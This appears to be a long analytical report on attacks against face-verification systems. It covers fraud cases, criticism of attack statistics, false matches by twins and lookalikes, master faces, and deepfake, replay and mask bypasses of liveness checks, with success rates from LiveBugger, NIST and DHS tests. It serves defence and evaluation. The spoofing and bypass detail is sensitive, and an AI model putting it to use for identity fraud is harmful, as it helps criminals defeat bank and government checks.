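Group-IB reports that it detected 5,702 accounts as fraudulent, but not how many of them passed the face check or received a loan. Dividing that number by the 8,065 attempts gives 71%, which therefore cannot be treated as a success rate.

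News reports changed the details of the case further. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* calls all 8,065 attempts injection attacks, but Group-IB describes them as deepfake photos. Injection is a likely route, since the white paper discusses it alongside the case, but Group-IB did not publish how many attempts used each route. Biometric Update's *Global fraud escalation drives new wave of biometric and continuous verification* says the attempts were "tied to $347 million in verified losses".

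That money is unrelated to the institution. Group-IB took the figure from Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, and gave it as a total for the second quarter of 2025. Resemble AI's *Q2 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025) counts 487 publicly reported deepfake incidents of all kinds and attributes $347.2 million to scams. The company's *Q2 2025 AI Deepfake Security Report* (2025) illustrates the total with a French woman who lost $850,000 to a fake Brad Pitt. Her case involved no face check, and she lost the money over 18 months, although the report says it was all stolen in three months.

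### Tax invoices and digital certificates

Face checks can also control who can issue documents. A criminal group that Chinese authorities prosecuted in 2021 deceived a government-run identity verification platform and issued false tax invoices. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market and manipulated them to pass the check.

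The newspaper values the false invoices at $76.2 million. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports "losses of over $77 million", but the value of the invoices is different from the amount lost. A business that buys a false invoice can deduct an expense it never had, so the state loses the tax on that amount and the seller earns a fee. If the deductions reduced buyers' taxes by 10% of the invoices' value (a rate chosen only for illustration), the state would have lost about $7.6 million.

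MITRE also calls the fraud an "adversarial attack". Machine-learning researchers often use that phrase for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by optimisation so that a network misclassifies them. Nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that the group did this. The group used pictures of the people it impersonated, which a network should recognise.

Spanish police arrested a man in the Murcia region on suspicion of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*. These certificates let the holder sign documents electronically, so one successful attempt could enable many later frauds. The suspect allegedly injected a live face swap into a video identity check and used special lighting to imitate the security features of identity documents. During one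 session, the video lagged and his own face appeared.

The accusation describes 38 attempts with 30 identities, so he must have persisted with at least one identity after the first attempt. It doesn't specify how many attempts worked.

### Attempts, successes and money

This comparison excludes frauds that deceive an employee or a relative on a video call, even when they involve a deepfake, because no software is checking a face. It therefore omits the best-known case, in which a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a call with fake colleagues.

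| Case | What the check guarded | Attempts | Confirmed successes | Money on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | New bank accounts | Not published | 47 accounts | Over €13,000 owed to the bank |
| Thailand | Existing bank accounts | Not published | Confirmed by police, no count | Not published |
| Vietnam | An existing bank account | 1 victim known | 1 theft, method inferred | Over $40,000 |
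| Indonesian lender | Loan applications | Over 1,100 | Some, no count | Not published |
| Unnamed institution | Loan applications | 8,065 | Not published | Not published |
| China | Tax invoices | Not published | Confirmed, no count | Invoices worth $76.2 million |
| Spain | Digital certificates | 38 | Not published | Not published |

None of these cases has a recorded count of both attempts and successes, so the success rate p can't be calculated from any of them. The Dutch man opened 47 accounts, but he may have submitted 50 applications or 5,000. The recorded sums don't measure profit either. Only the Vietnamese figure is money that criminals are known to have taken from a victim's account.

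Group-IB found sellers in criminal markets charging $10 to $50 for a deepfake photo or video, and $1,000 to $10,000 for software that swaps faces live. The first price is part of an attacker's cost per attempt, and the second is part of the fixed cost. The company also counted 15 usernames advertising deepfake services in 2023, 50 in 2024, and 53 by September 2025. The advertisements do not show that the products work, and some sellers may be swindling their customers.

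### Growth rates without counts

Suppliers of face checks see far more attacks than courts do, but they usually publish percentages rather than counts. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) reports that these attacks rose 741% in 2025, with increases of 14% in the first half of the year and 1,151% in the second. iProov sells liveness detection, and its announcement does not give the number of attacks.

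The percentages are consistent with one another. If 2024 had 100 attacks, with 36 in the first half and 64 in the second, then 2025 had about 41 in the first half and 800 in the second. But the same percentages would fit a rise from 100,000 attacks to 841,000. A bank cannot tell from them whether attacks on iPhones have become common or were very rare before. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* presented 741% as the overall increase, although iProov gave it for Apple's devices only.

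Other suppliers report much slower growth. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) puts the yearly increase in injection attacks at 40%, and FF News quotes a figure of 88% from the identity company Jumio. Each company counts the attacks its software detects among its own clients, so its figure can rise when it improves its detector or gains a client in a heavily attacked country, even if criminals are not attacking more often.

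Growth in the number of checks can have the same effect. In another paper, Entrust shows the rate of suspected injection attacks rising in late 2023 and 2024, then levelling off through 2025. The number of attacks could still have risen 40% at a stable rate if the company processed about 40% more checks. The rate matters more to a designer because it determines what share of applicants are likely to be attackers.

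Breakdowns by method are more useful, but also flawed. A report by the identity companies Liminal and Unico, summarised by Biometric Update, attributes 30.9% of cases to physical presentation attacks, 45.8% to simple injection attacks, and 23.3% to advanced deepfakes or manipulated monitors. This suggests photos and screens held up to a real camera remain common, even though injection gets more attention. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports 28.1% for live video deepfakes and 17.6% for face swaps. It defines face swaps as happening in real time, so an attack like the one alleged in Spain could fit either category.

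The broadest statistics are the least informative about attacks on face checks. Lim (2025) reported in *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* that more than 70% of new enrolment attempts at some firms were fake. This figure describes the worst-affected firms, and it may include attempts that failed or didn't use a false face. Interpol found that 55% of the cybercrimes reported in Africa during 2025 involved AI, but that includes crimes that didn't involve a face check.

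Official warnings carry authority but add few cases. The Indian advisory of June 2026 describes five stages, from first contact with a victim to a fraudulent approval. It names account recovery among the possible targets, though no case in the table involves it. Debroy reports that the advisory says deepfakes "can potentially" pass a check without adequate deepfake detection. The Thai police statement supports that forecast.

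### What recurs, and what has not appeared

In every case above, the attackers started with real people's data. They got the documents and faces from a false flat advertisement, a malicious app, social media or a black market. Where the reports describe the pictures, the attackers edited or synthesised them to suit the check. Most of the attacks targeted remote checks that used pictures from a device the attacker controlled. The same person or small group then repeated the method across dozens or thousands of identities. The malware cases differ mainly in that the criminals were after existing accounts.

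Researchers have studied several attacks that none of these criminals used: adversarial examples in the strict sense, printed patterns worn on the face, realistic masks, back doors in the face-recognition model, and poisoned training data. Group-IB warns of data poisoning and says that attackers have planted malicious samples in public datasets, but it does not connect this to a face check. None of the criminals in these cases fooled an on-device check like Face ID.

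The record is biased, however, towards attackers who made mistakes. ABN AMRO noticed a man's selfie beside a woman's passport, and the Spanish suspect's video lagged. A fraudster who avoided such errors might never appear in a police file. Institutions also have reasons to keep quiet, and neither Group-IB nor the Dutch prosecutors named the deceived institution. Suppliers can count only the attacks their software detects, so a method it never detected would be missing from their statistics.

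This uncertainty is greater for some methods than for others. A back door could let an attacker in with a picture that nobody had reason to examine, and the bank might record the loan as an ordinary bad debt. An adversarial example with changes too small to see could go unnoticed in the same way. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used these two methods, though a criminal who can buy a deepfake for $50 has little need for either. A printed pattern or a mask is harder to overlook because it would be visible in the stored selfie. In the Dutch case, investigators studied the selfies closely enough to identify places where the man had stayed by their backgrounds.

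## Who can pass without imitating the owner?

Some people can pass a face check without faking the owner's face. A few have faces that the network wrongly matches to the owner's. Others use the owner's real face, with or without the owner's consent, or enrol their own face in its place. Liveness detection does little against most of them, because a live person is in front of the camera.

### One account or a million

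At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger with five independent tries at one account succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵, or about 0.05%. A stranger who makes one try at each of a million accounts can expect about 100 matches.

A lockout after five failures does nothing against the second stranger, who never tries an account twice. The company also has to count attempts by phone or network connection, or detect that the same face is being tried on different accounts. The lockout works better against the first stranger than the formula suggests. The formula treats the five tries as independent, as if five different people made them, but one person's face gives nearly the same embedding each time.

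Spreading attempts across many accounts is also expensive. If each success brings in $1,500, as in the earlier example, an attempt at these odds earns 15 cents on average, so the attack is profitable only if each attempt costs less than that. The attacker must also reach the face check on every account, which may take a password. For on-device checks, the attacker would need a million stolen phones.

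An attacker can improve the odds by choosing targets. With photos of 10,000 customers, the attacker could use a computer to compare each one with their own face and expect about one match. They would then need to try only that account, though the bank's network might score the pair differently. Most people probably have a match in a large enough collection. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) describes an earlier study in which 92% of the people in one dataset had at least one false match at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Chance alone would produce that share in a dataset of about 2,500 people.

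### Twins, siblings and children

Family members are much more likely than strangers to pass as the owner. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms submitted to NIST on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it falsely matched unrelated people of the same sex in 1 in 10,000 comparisons. At that setting, five of the most accurate algorithms accepted identical twins as each other in 99.5% to 99.6% of comparisons. The rate was 78% to 85% for fraternal twins of the same sex and 3% to 16% for those of opposite sexes.

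Algorithms that did better on ordinary photos were no better at telling same-sex twins apart. Raising the threshold enough to separate them would reject too many genuine users. Most of the pairs came from a twins festival, where both siblings were photographed on the same day, so their similarity scores may be somewhat higher than for selfies taken years apart. But same-sex twins also scored above the threshold in lower-quality immigration photos.

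Skin texture might distinguish twins, and Hanaoka and colleagues suggest at least 120 pixels between the eyes for measuring it. ArcFace's entire input is only 112 pixels wide, so the network never receives that detail. Irises may work better. In images from the same festival, NIST found no evidence that identical twins' irises were more alike than those of unrelated people.

Unrelated lookalikes cause a milder version of the problem. In *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022) found that such pairs significantly raised the false match rate. They trained a second classifier to tell lookalikes from genuine users. It accepted about 2.7% of lookalikes and rejected about 2.7% of genuine users. A bank that ran it on every check would wrongly flag about 27,000 of every million genuine attempts, far more than a good face-recognition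 algorithm rejects on well-taken photos.

Apple warns that its figure of less than 1 in 1 million doesn't apply to everyone. A false match is more likely for twins and siblings who look like the user and for children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Turning on Face ID with a mask raises the probability further for these groups. Apple gives no numbers for these cases and recommends a passcode to anyone who is concerned. RBS's *how secure is face id* repeats Apple's original odds and a similar caveat for the bank's customers.

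Early Face ID users reported that relatives could unlock their phones. 9to5Mac's *Mother shows how her iPhone X can be unlocked* describes a 10-year-old who could reliably open his mother's phone, and MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) covers videos of brothers. These demonstrations show that such matches happen, but not how often.

A relative at home can attempt to pass without stealing a phone or trying a million accounts. Each attempt takes almost no effort, and the relative may want only one success. A payment limit or a second proof of identity kept off the phone reduces the damage.

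### Groups with a higher false match rate

An overall false match rate can hide large differences between groups. *Apple Face ID* (Afonin, 2025) reports that NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. Researchers usually treat this as a fairness problem, but it also gives attackers a reason to target some accounts over others.

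Suppose a system's false match rate is 1 in 10,000 among white customers and 10 to 100 times as high in another group. An attacker from that group who targets its members would succeed once in every 100 to 1,000 attempts. At $1,500 per success, the attacker would make an average of $1.50 to $15 per attempt, instead of 15 cents. The higher figure is close to the $20 that each attempt cost in the earlier example. Customers in that group would also face more of the risk.

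A test on random pairs can easily miss the problem. If the group makes up 5% of the test collection, only 0.25% of random pairs have both people in it. Even if the false-match rate were ten times as high within the group, the overall rate would rise only from 1 to about 1.02 in 10,000.

The size of the gap depends on the product. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that NIST tests any algorithm submitted, including early ones that companies are less likely to sell. The association represents the industry, but its point is a good reason for buyers to ask for results by demographic group for the exact version they will use. Afonin says that Face ID was not among the algorithms with the large gaps, but this is weak evidence of how it performs across groups, because NIST did not test Apple's hardware.

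### Master faces

A master face is an artificial face that matches many different people. Such faces can exist because networks spread embeddings unevenly over the sphere. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that master faces lie in dense areas, where one point is close to many people. The idea of a master face came from fingerprint research, and *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) applied it to faces.

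Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched for such faces with a generator, a neural network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic portrait. They looked for the list

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, s\big(f(G(z)),\, f(x)\big) > T \,\Big]$$

$G(z)$ is the portrait the generator makes from the list $z$, $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, and $f$ and $T$ are the network and the threshold, as before. $D$ is a collection with one picture per person. The bold 1 equals 1 for each person the portrait matches and 0 for everyone else. So $z^{*}$ is the list whose portrait matches the most people.

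The search started with random lists, scored their portraits and produced new lists similar to the best ones. After finding one master face, the team removed everyone that face matched and searched again among the rest, repeating this until they had nine.

In a standard collection of 5,749 people, nine faces together matched 63.9% of the people when tested with the Dlib network, 43.8% with FaceNet and 44.2% with SphereFace. FaceNet and SphereFace were set to a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000, at which nine random faces would match about 0.9%. However, the team had tuned the nine faces on the same 5,749 people. In a fairer test, single faces tuned on part of the collection matched 17% to 22% of 1,711 other people.

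Many of the master faces looked like elderly men. Shmelkin and colleagues note that white men over 60 are common in the collection and usually less varied than younger men, so one face can match more of them.

The attack worked much less well on newer networks. Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022), in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, repeated the search on three of them, and nine faces matched only about 6% to 9% of the same collection. Their 3D master faces matched 40% to 50% of people, but they tested them on only 116 people and used lenient thresholds. One of the two 3D networks had a false match rate of 3.6%, so even nine random faces could have matched up to about 32% of people.

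Those searches had direct access to the network under attack. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested the published master faces on six newer networks that had not been used to make them. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, about as many as a random stranger's face would. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reported higher coverage than the original 43.8%, and its method also let the attacker choose whose face the images resembled, but it did not solve the problem of attacking an unknown network.

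Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, found a partial way around it. Many companies rent face matching from a large supplier and publicly name that supplier, so an attacker can become a customer too. The attacker can then submit pictures and use the similarity scores to learn how the supplier's network arranges faces, without access to the network itself. Paik and Hwang used this method to find well-placed points and generate a face for each, which cost about $100 for Amazon's service.

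| Study | Networks | False match rate | Faces tried | People matched | Random faces would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shmelkin and colleagues | FaceNet, SphereFace | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 44% | about 0.9% |
| Friedlander and colleagues | Three newer ones | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 6–9% | about 0.9% |
| Terhörst and colleagues | Six not used in the search | 1 in 1,000 | 1 (average) | 0.01–0.31% | about 0.1% |
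| Paik and Hwang | Amazon's service | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.14–0.16% | about 0.05% |
| Paik and Hwang | ElasticFace | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.44% | about 0.05% |

Five tries on each of a million accounts would thus open about 1,400 to 1,600 of them with Amazon's network, compared with about 500 for random faces. At $1,500 per success, that is still less than 50 cents per attempt. The experiment also compared digital images directly and attacked no working service. A generated face would still have to fool liveness detection, which a stranger using their own face would not. Nguyen and colleagues found that master faces generally still matched when printed or shown on a screen, but they tested systems without liveness detection.

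Suppliers can make the search harder by adding random noise to the scores they return, as Paik and Hwang propose. A human reviewer may also help, because Paik and Hwang's master faces looked like white men but also matched women and people of other ethnic groups, and anyone who saw both pictures would notice the mismatch.

### The owner's real face

More accurate face matching does not help when the owner is asleep, under threat, deceived or working with the attacker, because the face in front of the camera is the owner's.

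Face ID protects sleeping owners by checking for open, attentive eyes, but users can turn this check off. According to Afonin, Tencent researchers showed in 2019 that modified glasses placed on a sleeping person could defeat the check. A bank can guard against approvals made with a sleeping owner's face by also requiring something the sleeper can't supply, such as a PIN.

A robber can unlock a phone by holding it up to the owner's face. In 2018 the FBI, with a warrant, unlocked a suspect's iPhone the same way. An iPhone owner with a moment's warning can make the phone require a passcode by holding down the side button and a volume button, then canceling the emergency screen, but a robber can demand the passcode too.

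A bank can limit the loss by capping payments and delaying large transfers to new recipients. A day's delay gives the owner time to wake up, get to safety or have second thoughts, though it also holds up legitimate payments. Showing the recipient and the amount during the face check helps customers who think they are approving something else. This does little for someone who believes the scammer's story, so the bank also has to look for unusual payments.

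Some owners open an account honestly, pass every check and then rent or sell it to a criminal. The document is authentic and the face matches it, so onboarding has worked as designed. Repeating the face check when someone uses the account from a new phone may expose a buyer who can no longer reach the seller, but an owner who rents out the account can come back and pass again, perhaps for another fee. The bank has a better chance of detecting the arrangement from the account's activity, for example if money arrives from many strangers and leaves within minutes. Low limits on new accounts make them less valuable to rent.

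### A thief who enrols another face

An iPhone's passcode can unlock it at any time in place of the owner's face, and also opens the passcode settings. If a phone lets anyone who knows the passcode enrol a new face, a thief who has watched the owner type it can enrol their own. Face ID can store a second appearance, so the owner's face may still work.

The thief then passes on-device checks as a genuine user, including those that a bank's app requests. A more accurate network would only recognise the thief more reliably. Locking the phone remotely isn't enough, because the thief can unlock it with the passcode.

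The phone can prevent this by requiring an already enrolled face as well as the passcode, or by imposing a waiting period before a new face works. If the phone reports that its enrolled faces have changed, the bank's app can stop accepting the phone's face check until the customer proves their identity another way. A server check would also help, because it compares the thief's face with the bank's template. The bank must then make sure that the stolen phone, with its text messages and email, isn't enough to replace that template through account recovery.

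## Can a photo, a mask or a synthetic video pass for a live person?

An attacker who looks nothing like the owner has to present a false face, and liveness detection has to recognise it as false. Good current liveness tests stop nearly all printed photos and simple video replays, and the best also detect silicone masks. Synthetic video is a bigger problem. In 2022, fakes made from one photo of the victim got past most of the commercial tests researchers tried. Results since then vary widely between products, so much depends on which test a company has bought.

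### What the tests measure

Printing a face or showing it on a screen coarsens skin texture, shifts colours and can add a moiré pattern, the wavy bands that appear when a camera photographs a grid of pixels. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yu, Zhao and Lei, 2022) reviews tests that measure these defects. Such tests need sharp pictures, and good prints and detailed masks can pass them. An injected synthetic video involves no paper or screen, so a detector has to find traces of the synthesis instead.

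Other tests measure the pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software can detect the rhythm in ordinary video. A mask covers the skin and shows no pulse. A replayed video of the owner may still show one, unless compression has removed the faint colour changes.

A depth sensor measures the shape of whatever is in front of it, so it detects anything flat. A mask is shaped like a face, so depth sensing alone does little against it. Near-infrared cameras help because skin reflects infrared light differently from paper, glass or resin. A mask maker therefore has to match the material as well as the shape.

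Many apps ask the user to blink, nod or turn their head. A printed photo can't do this, although attackers have cut out the eyes and blinked through the holes. A recording passes if it shows the right movements, and a face swap passes if the attacker makes them. Some apps ask the user to say digits aloud, so that the software can check the sound and whether the lip movements match it. An attacker using a face swap can mouth the digits while a voice synthesiser produces the sound.

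The phone's screen can also flash random colours while the camera records their reflection from the face, a method described in *Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022). An old recording would show the wrong colours, and a flat screen would not reflect them as a face does, but a mask is solid and reflects the light too. A live face swap could in principle show the right colours, because the flashes fall on the attacker's real face and the swap takes its lighting from the attacker's video. An animated photo takes its lighting from the photo, so it should do worse. These are deductions from how the methods work, and an actual swap may reproduce the reflections poorly.

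### Phones with and without a depth sensor

Phones measure depth in two main ways. One is structured light, the method behind Face ID's projected dots. The other, time of flight, measures how long light takes to return, which costs more but works better outdoors and at a distance. Yu and colleagues rate the usual cameras against three kinds of attack:

| Camera | Printed photo | Video on a screen | 3D mask |
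|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Depth only | Good | Good | Poor |
| Near-infrared only | Good | Good | Medium |
| Colour and depth | Good | Good | Medium |
| Colour and near-infrared | Good | Good | Good |
| All three | Good | Good | Good |

The ratings are broad judgements rather than error rates, but the physics supports them. A tablet showing a deepfake is flat, so a phone with a depth sensor can reject it however realistic the picture is. A phone without one has to estimate depth from shading or movement in a colour picture. Yu and colleagues point out that this problem has no unique solution, because different shapes can produce the same picture.

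To fool an on-device check, an attacker has to beat the sensor in the owner's phone. But if a bank's server accepts colour video from phones without depth sensors, the attacker can use such a phone even if the customer's phone has a depth sensor. A depth sensor helps the bank only if the bank requires depth data and can trust where it came from.

### From paper to virtual heads

Li and colleagues trace the early attacks to a 2009 demonstration at Black Hat, a security conference, where researchers bypassed facial login with a single picture. Developers responded by testing for blinking and nodding, on the assumption that a false face would keep still. Attackers got around these tests with photos that had the eyes cut out and with replayed videos.

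Masks were initially too expensive for most researchers to study. According to Yu and colleagues, the five public collections of ordinary colour images released between 2010 and 2015 for research on detecting fake faces contained only prints and replays, with at most 50 people in each. Detectors trained on those collections therefore had no examples of masks to learn from. A collection from 2021 has more than 40,000 videos of masks made of transparent plastic, plaster and resin.

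In *Virtual U*, Xu, Price and colleagues (2016) built a textured 3D model of a person's head from a handful of social media photos and animated it to smile or raise an eyebrow. They showed the model on the screen of a virtual-reality device. When the device moved, the software redrew the head from the new angle, so it looked solid even though they had not made a physical replica.

A virtual head shown on a flat display got past several face-authentication products, defeating tests that work out depth from movement. When a camera moves past a real head, the nose shifts against the ears, while all parts of a flat photo move together. The virtual head reproduced the shifts of a real one. Xu and colleagues concluded that systems relying only on colour pictures and camera motion need another source of evidence. A depth sensor would provide it, because it would detect that the display is flat.

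### How one photo can blink

With deepfake methods, attackers no longer need to build a head for each victim. The attacker supplies a picture of the victim and a "driving" video of somebody else, often the attacker. A face swap replaces the face in the driving video with the victim's, so the pose, background and lighting come from that video. Face reenactment, or animating a photo, warps the victim's picture to copy the movements in the video.

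Either way, a live person makes the movements and can read the instruction on the screen. If the instruction is to blink, the attacker blinks. The victim's photo may show only open eyes, but the network has learned from many other faces what closed eyelids look like and fills them in. It fills in the side of the face the same way when the attacker turns, though large turns tend to look worse.

Face swaps depended on the attacker's driving video, while animated photos depended more on the victim's picture. At one supplier that Li and colleagues tested, face swaps succeeded 96% of the time when the driving video could itself pass the liveness test, and 51% when it could not. At another supplier, animated photos succeeded 49% of the time when the victim's photo could pass a still-image test, and 26% when it could not. Attackers can record a better video of themselves, but they may have little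 choice of victim photos.

### The LiveBugger experiments

Li and colleagues built LiveBugger, a system for testing how well commercial liveness detection withstood deepfakes. They tested six large Chinese suppliers, which they didn't name, and assumed an attacker with one photo of the victim and no knowledge of the suppliers' models. In a *black-box* attack like this, the attacker can submit pictures and read the results but can't inspect the software.

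Li and colleagues used six synthesis methods published between 2018 and 2020. For the video tests, they used photos of 40 victims and a small set of driving videos. A fake succeeded only if it passed the liveness test, passed deepfake detection where the supplier had any, and matched a different photo of the victim. The table gives the highest success rates reported for any one method.

| Kind of test | Suppliers tested | Highest success rates |
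|---|---|---|
| Still image | 5 | 56% and 78% at two suppliers, over 95% at two others |
| Silent video | 5 | Over 40% at every supplier, over 90% at one |
| Spoken digits | 4 | Over 60% at one supplier, about 60% at another that checked the lips |
| Requested movements | 2 | About 80% at one supplier |

Ordinary replays succeeded much less often, with no more than 5% getting through at the two suppliers where the team tried them. The suppliers had largely dealt with this older attack, but their defences did not protect against the newer one.

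Success depended heavily on the method, and some methods failed completely against some suppliers. Only two suppliers had deepfake detection, and it was erratic. One supplier's detector stopped every video from one method, although nearly all had passed that supplier's liveness test. The same detector accepted about 60% of face swaps from another method and only 37% of genuine videos.

One supplier accepted 78% of the best fake still images but only 68% of genuine ones. The researchers had made the fakes by swapping victims' faces into pictures that the supplier already accepted, which gave them suitable lighting and backgrounds. The genuine pictures came from a research collection of social media images, not from customers following instructions on a screen, so the comparison probably overstates how often these products would reject real users.

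Random challenges helped surprisingly little. One supplier checked the spoken digits and the face separately, so the team could add a synthetic voice to a video of the victim. The supplier claimed to check lip movements, but it accepted a video in which the lips didn't move. Another supplier compared the lips with the digits, which cut the attack's success rate to zero until the team recorded driving videos with the right lip movements. Longer strings of digits made no difference.

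None of the movement tests checked whether the video was continuous. The researchers had found this kind of gap by submitting real videos with their frames shuffled. Five volunteers recorded each possible movement in advance, and the researchers joined the clips in the order the test requested. At one supplier, the attack's success rate stayed at around 80% whether the test asked for one movement or four. Even an unpredictable challenge could be easy to meet, because the software checked for the movement but not how it was produced.

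Suppliers outside China were vulnerable too. Those in Germany, France and Korea accepted between 52% and 90% of the fakes. Li and colleagues also tested four suppliers' demonstration apps and bypassed three. The fourth checked for continuity and rejected the joined clips. A specially recorded video lowered its attack confidence score from 0.99 to about 0.5, but the team could not fully bypass it.

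Finally, the team tested four working apps: an airline's, an insurer's, a financial company's and a city's citizen card. Volunteers opened accounts and let the team attack those accounts with injected synthetic video. The attack worked on all four apps, which each had between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads. The team recorded only whether each app could be beaten, so these trials don't give a success rate. But they show that the weakness extended beyond a supplier's test service to working apps, and that an app could inherit it from the supplier.

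The suppliers acknowledged the findings, and one announced a deepfake detection project. Detectors and synthesis methods have both changed since then, so the percentages describe the products of that time.

### Newer and independent tests

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. It tested only passive algorithms, which judge existing pictures without asking the user to do anything. NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. The table shows the best result for each attack in which someone tried to pass as another person. These results come from different algorithms.

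| Attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are rejected | Genuine images rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with the edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

The results for silicone masks are encouraging, though NIST had only 207 pictures of them. If those pictures were independent, a detector that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of around 1.4%. The last row is more worrying for a bank, because even the best algorithm for that attack would have to turn away one genuine customer in five to stop 99% of attempts. A bank also can't choose a different algorithm for each attack, because it doesn't know in advance which attack it will face.

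Ngan and colleagues did not cover depth or infrared sensors, systems that ask the user to move, or injected video. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested active systems, which ask the user to do something, as well as passive ones. In its first round of tests, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update. The median error rate on screens and printouts was 2%, but one system's was 88%. Results also varied significantly between phone models.

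DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems in another evaluation in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, liveness detection was "far worse than matching", though better than the software that checks identity documents. One active system, from Identy.io, let no attacks through, the best result of the 18 (Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*). Of the 12 passive systems, only Paravision's met all the department's performance thresholds, according to the company's own *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026).

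Paravision also claims that it beat the best active system on security. No system can beat a miss rate of zero, so the company must have chosen the "best" active system by some other standard. The comparison is uneven in any case, because the active tests involved real users while the passive tests used samples collected earlier (*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation*, 2026).

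Buyers also need to check which types of attack a supplier's announcement covers. Facephi, which entered a DHS evaluation, describes three classes: prints and still images on screens (A), paper masks and replayed videos (B), and sophisticated attacks that need special equipment (C). According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, another supplier, Aware, says that its active system stopped all attacks in classes A and B and its passive system stopped all those in class C. A buyer would need a single product that stops all three classes.

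The most recent evidence on live face swaps comes from a small experiment in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. Six volunteers used two publicly available face-swap programs to impersonate 24 people. In each session, the person sat still for two seconds and then made at least five movements in random order. A detector not trained on either program scored the video for signs of synthesis.

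The team measured how often the detector rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The detector scored 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 when the team averaged its results over the movements.

Movement helped here, unlike in most of Li and colleagues' tests, because the system examined the video for flaws as well as checking that the user had obeyed. Those flaws are harder to avoid when synthesising a turning head than a still one. Turning or leaning the head gave higher scores than sitting still against both programs, but with only six volunteers the difference could be due to chance. Smiles and other expressions brought no clear gain.

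Covering part of the face with a hand made the detector less accurate against one program, and its score fell from 0.910 to 0.840. That program can leave the hand visible instead of drawing the false face over it. Firc and colleagues did not repeat the attack with this feature turned off, so they could not establish that it caused the drop. Still, a movement that exposed older fakes may be a poor choice against newer ones.

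The attacks were also slower. The median time to complete a movement was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds with the two programs, partly because the computer needed time to produce each frame. Response time alone scored 0.732. It is a useful clue, but a faster computer could shorten the delay, and a genuine customer may also be slow.

With all its checks combined, the system missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%), a rejection rate few banks could accept. The miss rate is also uncertain, since the true rate could be as high as about 10% even if all 72 attacks were independent.

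### Why unfamiliar cameras and attacks cause errors

Liveness detectors learn from examples taken with particular cameras. Suppose a detector scores images by sharpness. On the phone used for training, live faces score 7 to 9 and printed photos 3 to 5, so the engineers set the cut-off at 6. A cheaper phone takes softer pictures that all score 3 points lower. Live faces on that phone score 4 to 6, and the detector rejects almost everyone. Lowering the cut-off to 3.5 would let live users in, but it would also admit most of the printed photos on the first phone.

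Real detectors combine many features, but light, resolution and sensor noise can change those too. Yu and colleagues note that a detector trained on sharp pictures in normal light may perform poorly in dim light or at low resolution. This may partly explain why results in the DHS tests differed between phones.

Detectors can also learn to rely on cues outside the face. If most of the fakes in the training data show the edge of a tablet, a network can reduce its errors by detecting tablets and learn little about faces. NIST's results fit this explanation. Error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases considerably, when the edges of the photo or screen and the hands holding it were out of view. An attacker can get the same effect by holding the picture closer to the camera.

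One remedy is to train the network to estimate the depth of each part of the face instead of only labelling the picture live or fake. This pushes it to learn the shape of the face and ignore the background. The method suits prints and screens, which are flat, but it may miss a mask, which has depth of its own.

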